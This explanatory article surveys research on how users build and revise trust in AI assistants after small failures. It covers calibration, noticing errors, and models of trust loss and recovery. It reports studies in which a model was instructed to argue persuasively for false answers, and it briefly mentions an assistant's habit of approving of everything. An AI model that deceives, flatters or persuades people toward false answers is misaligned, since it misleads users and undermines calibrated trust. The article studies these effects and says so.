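# How repeated small failures shape users' lasting models of an AI assistant

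## What is a user's model of an assistant, and what is a small failure?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. The same program will draft a letter, explain a rash, fix a spreadsheet and plan a holiday, but it does some of these much better than others. Users have no list of what it does well, so they learn by asking and seeing what comes back, and what they learn affects what they ask next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have looked at this kind of learning since at least the 1980s, first with industrial controllers, autopilots and alarms and more recently with chatbots.

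A user asks an assistant for recipes, spreadsheet formulas and the rules on her income tax. The recipes work. The formulas mostly work, and when one doesn't, the spreadsheet shows an error and she asks again. Her first tax answer gives last year's limit for a deduction, which she notices because the new limit is on the form in front of her. Her second is six paragraphs long and never addresses her case. She has lost perhaps half an hour. She keeps asking for recipes and formulas but does not ask about tax again.

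Her *mental model* of the assistant is her set of working beliefs about what it can do, where it fails and why. She believes it is good with food, fine with formulas and out of date on tax. Her *trust* is her expectation that it will do a given task well, so it can vary from task to task. *Reliance* is what she does, meaning whether she asks and whether she acts on the answer. Each of the tax answers was a *small failure*, an error or breakdown that wastes the user's time or frustrates them but does no serious harm. If she had copied the old limit into her return and paid a penalty for it, the same answer would have done serious harm. She now has *topic-level distrust*, which means she distrusts the assistant on one subject but keeps using it for others. Deleting the app would have been *abandonment*, and only field studies can measure how often real users do that.

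*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later researchers still treat as foundational, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, the tax user, with a deadline at midnight and nobody to ring, might well ask the assistant again while expecting little from it. A company that sees only usage logs would misread people's trust in both cases.

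### Too little reliance and too much

The standard terms for relying on automation too little or too much come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation. They called neglect or underuse *disuse* and overreliance *misuse*. "Overreliance" is the safer word for AI assistants, since "misuse" of AI now usually suggests using it to do harm. For an assistant, disuse means not using it for a task it would have done well enough to justify using it. Overreliance means acting on its answers more than their reliability warrants.

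Lee and See give an industrial case of each. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. By contrast, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 2% of the checks without a fault. Over 100,000 checks, there will be 100 faults, 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. The device is right about 98% of the time, yet only about one alarm in 21 is real. A person who mostly notices the device when it sounds will form a low opinion of it from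 real experience, because the error rate a user sees can differ a good deal from the device's overall error rate.

Overreliance on assistants is also easy to find. In *Can you trust AI?*, the British consumer organisation Which? reported a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults. Around half of those who used AI trusted its information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, and one in six always or often relied on it for financial advice. This general trust may or may not suit the questions people ask. In tests by Which?, Microsoft's Copilot wrongly answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. A traveller who believes this won't know the assistant has failed until the airline refuses to pay.

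### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the assistant's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the machine's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which can lead to overreliance, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead to disuse.

Lee and See add two further measures, both of which matter for an assistant with many uses. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in reliability. It is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. *Specificity* can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to part of the system or the whole. Temporal specificity is whether trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's performance or only its long-run record.

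The table gives an invented assistant and four users, with trust written as the percentage of answers each user expects to be right.

| Task | Actual reliability | User A | User B | User C | User D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 95 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 95 |
| Formulas | 90 | 90 | 82 | 82 | 90 |
| Tax | 60 | 60 | 82 | 78 | 10 |

User A is calibrated throughout. User B has one opinion of the whole assistant, which is correct on average but doesn't help B judge its tax answers. User C has a separate opinion for each topic, but C's trust varies by only 6 points while the assistant's reliability varies by 35, so C's trust is specific but has poor resolution. User D resembles the woman with the two bad tax answers. D's trust is specific and clearly distinguishes the topics, but on tax it has fallen far below the assistant's actual reliability.

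A specific model can also be wrong because it sorts the assistant's errors into the wrong categories. People naturally group tax questions together, but the assistant's errors may not follow that grouping.

### Why an assistant is harder to learn than a machine with one job

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that theories of trust in automation were developed for machines that do a bounded task with output people can check. The owner of a smoke alarm can misjudge it, but every experience with it is evidence about how well it does its one job. An assistant does many tasks under one name and in one voice, some much more reliably than others. It writes as fluently about capital gains as about pancakes, so users can't tell from the writing which answers are less reliable.

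Users of an assistant also have less information on which to base their trust than plant operators do. Lee and See sort this information into performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for), and they note that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. A plant operator can learn roughly how a controller works and what it is for. Most users of an assistant cannot follow its process, and its purpose is too broad to help them much, so they have to rely on its performance, which for any one topic may be a handful of answers.

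The same model can look poor or excellent on the same subject, depending on the size of the question and how the model is used. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested current models on a set of US tax returns that accountants had written as tests. Working directly from the taxpayer's details and the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of returns entirely right, and 66% when it could search the web. It got 83% of individual cells right without search and 89% with it. When GPT-6 instead translated the forms into a computer program in a single pass, the program got 95% of returns right. In an analysis of the older GPT-5.5, Han and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in the longer chains of calculation.

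If a return had twenty lines, and each were right 83% of the time independently of the others, only about 2 or 3 returns in 100 would be entirely correct. The actual figure is 38 in 100, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the returns. Some taxpayers would see no mistakes and others would see several, and the two groups could form opposite mental models of the same assistant, each consistent with what they saw.

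The contrast is starker in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems across 17 kinds of task, one of which was counting faces. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which does well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. These scores appeared in July, and models released since then may do better. But a user in July who had watched Fable 5 write good code had no obvious reason to expect it to have trouble counting.

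Accuracy can also vary within what a user would call one topic. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that their accuracy on emerging news differed substantially by world region and fell sharply when prompts were imperfect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a formal account of this pattern, in which areas of high competence and high error are scattered across tasks. It argues that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if its local reliability is uneven and difficult to infer. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can determine whether it succeeds. For the tax user, even "it fails on this question" may be too broad a lesson, since a reworded version might have worked.

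The company behind an assistant can replace the underlying model overnight, and Fabes and colleagues stress that such an update can change the user's experience without the user realising that anyone chose to change it. Answers can shift from day to day anyway. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were consistently accurate, but others presented outdated policies or figures as current, applied one UK nation's rules to all four, or changed materially when the question was repeated.

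Users also see change where there is none. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, had people review and correct the output of simulated AI systems whose accuracy was held constant. In the experiment on finding objects in images, participants in every condition came to think the system was getting worse, while in the experiments on sorting texts by topic they came to think it was getting better. The researchers suspect that the kind of correction matters, because a box around an object is right or wrong, while the key words of a paragraph are partly a matter of opinion. Whatever the reason, a user's sense that an assistant "used to be better at this" is weak evidence about the assistant.

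### When is it right to stop asking?

The tax user's withdrawal could be a correct inference from bad answers, or it could be disuse, and her behaviour looks the same either way. Telling the two apart requires comparing the assistant's real reliability on the topic with that of her next-best option. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, that a machine's reliability is meaningful only relative to a standard, and the standard that matters is whatever the person would otherwise do.

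The comparison fits on one line. Let *a* be the chance that the assistant's answer is right and *b* the chance that the next-best option gives a right one. Let *S* be what it is worth to the user to be right instead of wrong, and let *c*<sub>a</sub> and *c*<sub>b</sub> be what each option costs in money, time and checking. The assistant is worth using when

(*a* − *b*) × *S* > *c*<sub>a</sub> − *c*<sub>b</sub>

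Say an assistant is right 60% of the time and takes $5 worth of effort to use, while an accountant is right 95% of the time and charges $200. If a correct answer is worth $300, a user who chooses the assistant loses $105 in expected value but saves $195, so she should ask the assistant. If a correct answer is worth $2,000, she loses $700 to save $195, so she should pay the accountant. The assistant is equally unreliable in both cases, so whether she should stop using it depends on how much a correct answer is worth.

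In practice she knows neither *a* nor *b*, but she can learn something about *a* from two bad answers in a row. An assistant that is right 80% of the time would fail twice in a row in 4% of cases, and one that is right half the time would in 25%, so two failures are about six times as likely with the worse assistant. This assumes the failures are independent. If both came from the same stale source, they are only slightly stronger evidence than one failure.

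The user's alternatives to the assistant get less attention than they should. Her next-best option might be the chat service of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reports that wrong answers from the IRS's live chat and chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found the agency's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable. The IRS therefore cannot say with confidence how well they work. She might instead read the form's instructions herself, but nobody has measured how often that leads to errors.

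People can choose their own judgement over a machine's even after learning that the machine is more accurate. In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each judgement they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten random slides, and they had to choose whether the detector's answers or their own would count. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own. Preferring a human to an algorithm that does at least as well is called *algorithm aversion*. The students' choice is a case of disuse, but distrust explains only part of it. When asked for their reasons in one of these experiments, 23% of participants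 wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves, while others thought it fairer to be rewarded for their own work. A book chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), adds a simpler cause, which is that people sometimes do not recognise that they have an alternative.

Based on the figures from Han and colleagues, whether the tax user was right to leave seems to depend on what she wanted from the assistant. If she wanted it to work out her whole return unaided, a success rate between 38% and 66% is a strong reason to go elsewhere. If she wanted help with single lines, and could check them against the form, she may have given up something useful. The 83% and 89% are only a rough guide to what she would get, because a cell in a test is not quite the same as a question a taxpayer types.

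## Which failures do users notice?

The tax user caught the out-of-date limit because her form showed the new one. Without the form, she would have gone on trusting the assistant about tax. A user can correct her mental model of the assistant after a failure only if she notices it. An error she misses looks like another correct answer, so it can even raise her trust.

Users notice some failures immediately, such as when the assistant gives no answer, mishears the request or sets the alarm for the wrong hour. They notice others when they act on the answer, as when code won't run or a recipe for four feeds only two. Some failures are never noticed, typically when the assistant gives a fluent false answer on a subject the user doesn't know. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI feedback on statistics exams, describes both extremes. Feedback that marked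 "0.30 euros" wrong when the solution was 30 cents would annoy students, but most would see that they had been right. A convincing but wrong explanation of a statistical concept would teach them the wrong concept.

Newcomers to a field may never notice an error that experts would see at once. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged answers to scholarly questions. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the initials as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then built a consistent explanation on the mistake. Anyone in the field would recognize that error, but the experts missed others. They rarely caught invented citation details, and then only by chance, as when one of them noticed errors in their own name. They found many more once the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for.

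Ordinary conversations contain many plausible errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations. Only 12 answers made factual claims, but 9 of those had at least one error, usually a number that was slightly off or an invented book title by a real author. In two cases the user had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

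### How often do users react?

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts. They found at least one failure in 63% of them. In 12% of the failed conversations, the user reacted, for instance by complaining, correcting the assistant or repeating the request. In 79%, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In the other 9%, the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

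The 79% probably overstates how many failures users miss. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with several turns, the share without a reaction was 50%. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user stops without getting what they wanted. Some of these users surely left because they had noticed the failure, but we can't tell them apart from users who left content with a bad answer by reading the transcript.

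These answers came from 2023 and 2024 models. When Potts and Sudhof gave newer models 2,000 of the single-message requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because these conversations contain no reply from the user.

Newer models may be losing their obvious failures faster than their hidden ones. Between the original answers and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, stalled conversations fell from 8.3% to 0.4% and off-topic drift from 3.7% to zero. Answers that rested on an unstated assumption fell only from 15.8% to 10.0%, and answers that gave more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Users can spot a stalled conversation much more easily than an unstated assumption.

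Users also differ in how many failures they expose. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a model rate users' skill with AI in about 27,000 WildChat conversations. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Among the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%. Multiplying these percentages gives a visible failure in about 38 of every 100 conversations for the most skilled users and about 3 of every 100 for the least skilled.

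This gap comes partly from harder tasks and partly from how skill was measured. Skill was rated from the same conversations, and users got credit for questioning and refining answers, which also makes failures visible. Still, skilled users succeeded more often at complex tasks, so the people with the most visible failures may also be getting the most from the assistant.

### Who checks?

Checking an answer can expose an error that isn't obvious. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, people reported double-checking answers to a moderate degree, and 38.9% said that high stakes prompted them to check. Users' actual behaviour may be more divided than this suggests. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot and web sources available. Of these participants, 82 consulted sources outside the chatbot on every question and 63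 never did.

The links that assistants supply don't seem to help users notice failures much. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several assistants. ChatGPT's users engaged most with the references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction was high, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

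Many people check only when they already suspect something. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reads through the results and looks further "if something seems off". This catches clumsy errors but misses fluent ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered a hallucination, something a model had made up. More than half of those participants named poor content quality as the main sign, so it is unclear how many well-written hallucinations they had accepted.

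Good writing can keep users from noticing errors. In an experiment reported in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's about 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers contained misinformation. In interviews they mentioned ChatGPT's polite, textbook-like style and thoroughness. ChatGPT makes far fewer programming errors now, but it still writes politely and at length.

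Users can also see a failure where there is none, because they judge advice partly by whether it matches what they already think. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) separately varied how often an advisor agreed with participants and how often it was right. When participants got no feedback, their reported trust depended on agreement, not accuracy. A user with a mistaken belief about tax may therefore count a correct answer against the assistant.

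### What outcome feedback changes

*Outcome feedback* is information from outside the assistant about whether its answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn with and without it. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size would be smoother. Students got about half the questions right, as expected from guessing.

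Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in online chats of up to five minutes. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make false claims. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the student's original answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and it was right for about half the students. After each conversation the students answered again and then saw the correct answer.

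The table shows how often students who had disagreed with the advisor ended up choosing its answer. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 128 students followed the same procedure but never saw the correct answers.

| Advisor's record | Conversation 1 | Conversation 4 | Conversation 5 | Conversation 5, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 88% |
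| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 89% |

Students relied less on the always-wrong advisor from the first conversation, before it had any record. This early gap probably reflects weaker arguments, since the advisor was arguing for a false answer against students who were confident of the true one. Feedback then changed how much students relied on each advisor. By the fourth conversation, reliance had fallen by 21 points for the always-wrong advisor and 23 for the half-right one, and had risen by 15 for the always-right one.

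Students were much less sure of their own answers in the fifth conversation, so the jump there doesn't mean that trust had recovered. Their confidence averaged 91% on the first four questions and 21% on the fifth, and people who are nearly guessing will often switch anyway. Jones and colleagues put the chance of switching without any persuasion at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's confidence from 0 to 1, which averaged 40% on the fifth question. Students who had just seen the always-wrong advisor fail four times still switched more often than that, at 61%.

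Without feedback, these students deferred equally to the always-wrong and always-right advisors in the fifth conversation, on a question they were unsure of. Yet they had noticed some of the errors. Across the first four conversations, the always-wrong advisor persuaded them in 53% of disagreements and the always-right one in 83%, so they often resisted a false argument. Afterwards, they also estimated that the always-right advisor had made fewer mistakes. Suspecting an error, or even resisting it, doesn't seem to be enough to change later reliance. People may need something outside the conversation to confirm that they were right.

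A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made the advisor's final task much harder. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer to the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, an advisor with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, against 21% for an advisor that had always been wrong. Without feedback, students failed to tell the two advisors apart. The figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that students preferred the worse advisor.

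Feedback can also teach users to trust an advisor that later gives a wrong answer. The students had good reason to trust an advisor with a perfect record, but 67% of them then made an error by following its advice. The advisor's arguments mattered too. In another version of the experiment, the advisor only stated an answer, without any conversation. When students received feedback, the advisor persuaded 25% of them if its record was perfect and 6% if it had always been wrong.

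In these experiments, undergraduates from one US university had five short conversations in a single sitting, with no reward for accuracy. In a fourth experiment, mainly a comparison with human advisors, feedback also affected reliance among adults from an online panel, but there was no group without feedback. Real assistants don't normally have instructions to defend false answers, and few are wrong every time, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT misleads people. The difference between feedback and no feedback is more likely to carry over to daily life, although feedback there is rarely as prompt and authoritative as it was in the experiments.

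### Second thoughts after two days

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight regular AI users for two weeks. Participants installed a browser extension that detected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and homework, and prompted them to rate each one. If a participant later opened an email that seemed related, the extension showed the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again. The extension captured 182 conversations, more than two-thirds of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of the 182 twice, on average 44 hours apart.

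| What participants rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the changes were for the worse, including the 15 answers that seemed more harmful the second time. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. This was the only statistically significant change in the ratings (*p* = 0.045), but the evidence is weak because there were only eight people and five separate tests. If the first ratings were high, they also had more room to fall than to rise. The survey itself affected at least one participant, who said the repeated questions had made them more wary of the AI's habit of approving of everything.

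The participants' reasons for changing their minds are more useful than the counts. Some had tried the advice, for example by running code. One had followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than expected, although that conversation was not among the rated ones. Others learned from another source, sometimes by accident. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, and might never have noticed the error if a colleague hadn't explained that the policy was no longer in force.

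Sometimes a related conversation or a Slack message led a participant to reconsider an old answer. The new judgement could also be more favourable. One participant discussed a school project with the assistant, read several papers, and then raised the scores for relevance and accuracy.

### Where distrust gathers

The number of failures a user perceives on a topic depends on how easy they are to see as well as on how many there are. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the chance that the user notices a wrong answer, and *f* the chance that the user takes a right answer for a wrong one. The share of answers that the user perceives as failures is then

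*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The invented assistant from earlier is strong on recipes and formulas and weak on tax. Suppose its user never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one and notices errors at the rates below.

| Task | Wrong answers per 100 | Chance of noticing each | Failures noticed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Formulas | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Tax | 40 | 10% | 4 |

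This user sees more than twice as many failures with formulas as with tax, although the tax answers are wrong four times as often. If she acts on what she has seen, she may stop asking for formulas that are usually right and keep trusting tax answers that often aren't. The first is disuse and the second is overreliance. The tax user reached the opposite view because her form happened to give her feedback.

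Users also notice failures unevenly in real conversations. In WildChat, visible failures were most over-represented in software development, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to checkable results and expert users who are ready to object. Programmers probably have some of the best evidence of what their assistant gets wrong and some of the longest lists of complaints, but that doesn't mean assistants fail most at programming.

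Harmful errors can be hard for users to notice. Two of the mistakes described in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* concerned health, and one of them understated the death rate from pregnancy in the United States. No error message would alert the user to that, as one might when a program fails. As Jones and colleagues point out, feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may come late, and the outcome usually has several possible causes. A rejected job applicant, for example, will seldom find out whether the assistant's advice on the covering letter contributed.

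## How much trust does a failure cost, and how fast does it return?

A user's trust falls when she notices a failure and rises again if the assistant then does well. John Lee and Neville Moray measured both changes in 1992 using a simulated pasteurisation plant, in an experiment that Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran the plant for 60 trials over three days, including ten training trials at the start. They could run each of the plant's two pumps and its heater automatically or by hand. After each trial, they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

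Trust fell and recovered gradually. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found the effects of faults "spread over several trials". Lee and See describe an exponential pattern in which the effect is largest right after the fault and then shrinks. They also distinguish acute faults, after which the machine works as well as before, from chronic faults, which are permanent. After an acute fault, trust falls and then recovers. With a chronic fault, it falls until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. For an assistant, a temporary server problem would be an acute fault, and a tax table that is always a year out of date would be a chronic one. A user who knew about the table could still find the assistant somewhat useful by looking up the new limits herself.

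Trust did not always recover fully when the machine did. Lee and See suggest one reason is that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic pump was working. With some kinds of automation, though, people can watch the machine without relying on it. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, so distrust can give people more evidence of how well it works, as long as they keep watching.

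### Trust as a running estimate

A simple model captures much of this behaviour. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as an estimate that the user updates after every success and failure:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the user's good experiences and *b* for her bad ones. Both start above zero because people have expectations before they have any experience. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The two weights can differ.

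A user with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 has a trust of 8/10, or 80%. If a failure adds 1 to *b*, her trust falls to 8/11, or 73%. If each success adds 1 to *a*, she needs four successes to get back to 80% (12/15). If a failure instead adds 3 to *b*, her trust falls to 8/13, or 62%, and she needs twelve successes to recover.

The first user is unbiased, in that she gives a failure the same weight as a success, and she still needs four successes to make up for one failure. Slow recovery is therefore not enough to show that someone is being unfair to the machine. If *p* is her trust before the failure, written as a fraction, the number of successes she needs is

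(weight of a failure ÷ weight of a success) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

An unbiased user with 95% trust in an assistant's recipes needs 19 good recipes to make up for a bad one. If she has 60% trust in its tax answers, she needs only one or two good answers to offset a bad one. A failure is stronger evidence against high trust than against low trust, so it takes more successes to offset.

Oddly, the number doesn't depend on how much experience she has, but the size of the fall does. The table shows how the fall varies with experience for three users who all start at 80%.

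| Starting values | Trust after a failure of weight 1 | Trust after a failure of weight 3 | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 4, *b* = 1 | 67% | 50% | 4 or 12 |
| *a* = 8, *b* = 2 | 73% | 62% | 4 or 12 |
| *a* = 80, *b* = 20 | 79% | 78% | 4 or 12 |

An early failure reduces trust much more than a late one. This matters for assistants because a user may have a hundred experiences with recipes and only two or three with tax, so a failure on tax is still an early one.

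Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. Participants steered the drones while checking their pictures for threats, and the drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for failures than for successes. Given each person's trust ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, the model predicted the other ratings with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100. An older type of model, based on Lee and Moray's, was off by about 10.

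The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model; "oscillators", whose trust swung widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust on almost every trial, however well the drones performed.

The model also assumes that the machine's reliability never changes and that users learn at once whether each attempt succeeded. Neither assumption holds for most assistants. After an update, old failures are weaker evidence about the current assistant, so a sensible user would discount them, but in the model they keep their full weight. A failure can add to *b* only if the user notices it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who never saw the correct answers kept deferring to an advisor that was always wrong.

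### Do people give failures too much weight?

Yang and colleagues tracked trust through many more failures than Lee and Moray had. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they had to identify which of two pictures they had already seen. On each trial they made an initial choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

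| Participant's first choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. Trust fell most when participants gave up a correct answer to follow the aid, and less when they ignored the aid and got the answer right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same mistake in both cases. By the same logic, the tax user should lose less trust over an outdated limit she catches on her form than over one she copies into her return.

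Most of the three-to-one asymmetry could come from people weighing the evidence fairly, rather than overweighting failures. If an unbiased learner's trust is a running estimate *p*, a failure lowers it by *p* / (1 − *p*) times as much as a success raises it. That ratio is exactly three at 75% trust, and participants' trust at the end averaged 57, 74 or 82, depending on the group.

A better test is the level at which trust settles after long experience. If the machine's reliability is *r*, an unbiased user's trust approaches *r*. If a user gives each failure three times the weight of a success, her trust approaches *r* / (*r* + 3(1 − *r*)), which is lower. The next table compares both predictions with the final ratings that Yang and colleagues recorded.

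| Aid's reliability | Unbiased user settles at | User with triple-weight failures settles at | Average trust after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 44 | 57 |
| 80% | 80 | 57 | 74 |
| 90% | 90 | 75 | 82 |

All three groups ended up between the two predictions, which suggests that people overweight failures, but by less than three to one. This reading is only rough, because trust may not have settled after 40 trials, and the top of the scale was "I trust it completely", which is not quite the same as expecting every answer to be right.

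More recent evidence points to a different problem. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% on the three tasks. In each of ten trials per task, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, saw whether it was right, and estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

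The researchers had asked participants beforehand what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. They used the replies to estimate how firmly each person held an opinion, which is the size of *a* + *b* in the running estimate, and therefore how far that person ought to move. Participants' estimates then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as those of an unbiased learner with the same starting beliefs. Someone who underreacts like this loses less trust after a failure than the evidence warrants, and regains less after a success.

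In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved about as far as the unbiased benchmark. That comparison excludes every case in which someone didn't react, so it doesn't show that people are generally good learners. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it. Still, the finding affects how to read a graph of average trust, because a fall of 7 points could mean that every user lost 7, or that one in three lost 21 and the rest lost nothing.

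Biswas and colleagues also fitted 18 models to each person's ratings on each task. A model in which the person never updates fitted best most often, in 233 of 656 cases. Among models in which people do update, one with separate weights for successes and failures fitted best most often. This gives some support to Guo and Yang's model, though ten ratings are very few for fitting a model. When the researchers generated artificial ratings from the separate-weights model, their method identified it only 40% of the time.

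### Five confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured trust by having people bet money, because giving a rating costs them nothing. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw whether they had won or lost. The questions were about invented facts because participants in a trial with real questions had looked up the answers.

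The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. In its normal mode it was right 70% of the time, and it was generally more confident when it was right (45–85%) than when it was wrong (20–55%). A control group of 39 people saw only normal answers. A second group, of 30, saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. A third group, of 40, saw the same sequence, except that the five answers were correct and given with only 10–40% confidence.

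Bets averaged about 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw confident mistakes. The control group judged 89% of answers correctly, and the other group 78%. After the five miscalibrated answers, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, and the group that had seen confident mistakes earned 4.0. Hesitant but correct answers reduced bets by a smaller but still statistically significant amount, and reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents per question. An assistant that sounds unsure when it is right may therefore annoy people less than one that sounds confident when it is wrong, but leave them nearly as badly off.

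The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes across groups of 27 to 39 people. In the table, the change in bets compares the same people's bets before and after the mistakes, and earnings cover the 19th question onward.

| Confident mistakes | Change in bets (cents) | Earnings per question (cents) | Average bet, up to question 40 / after | Correct judgements, up to question 40 / after |
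|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.3 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 92% / 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 / 6.4 | 87% / 88% |
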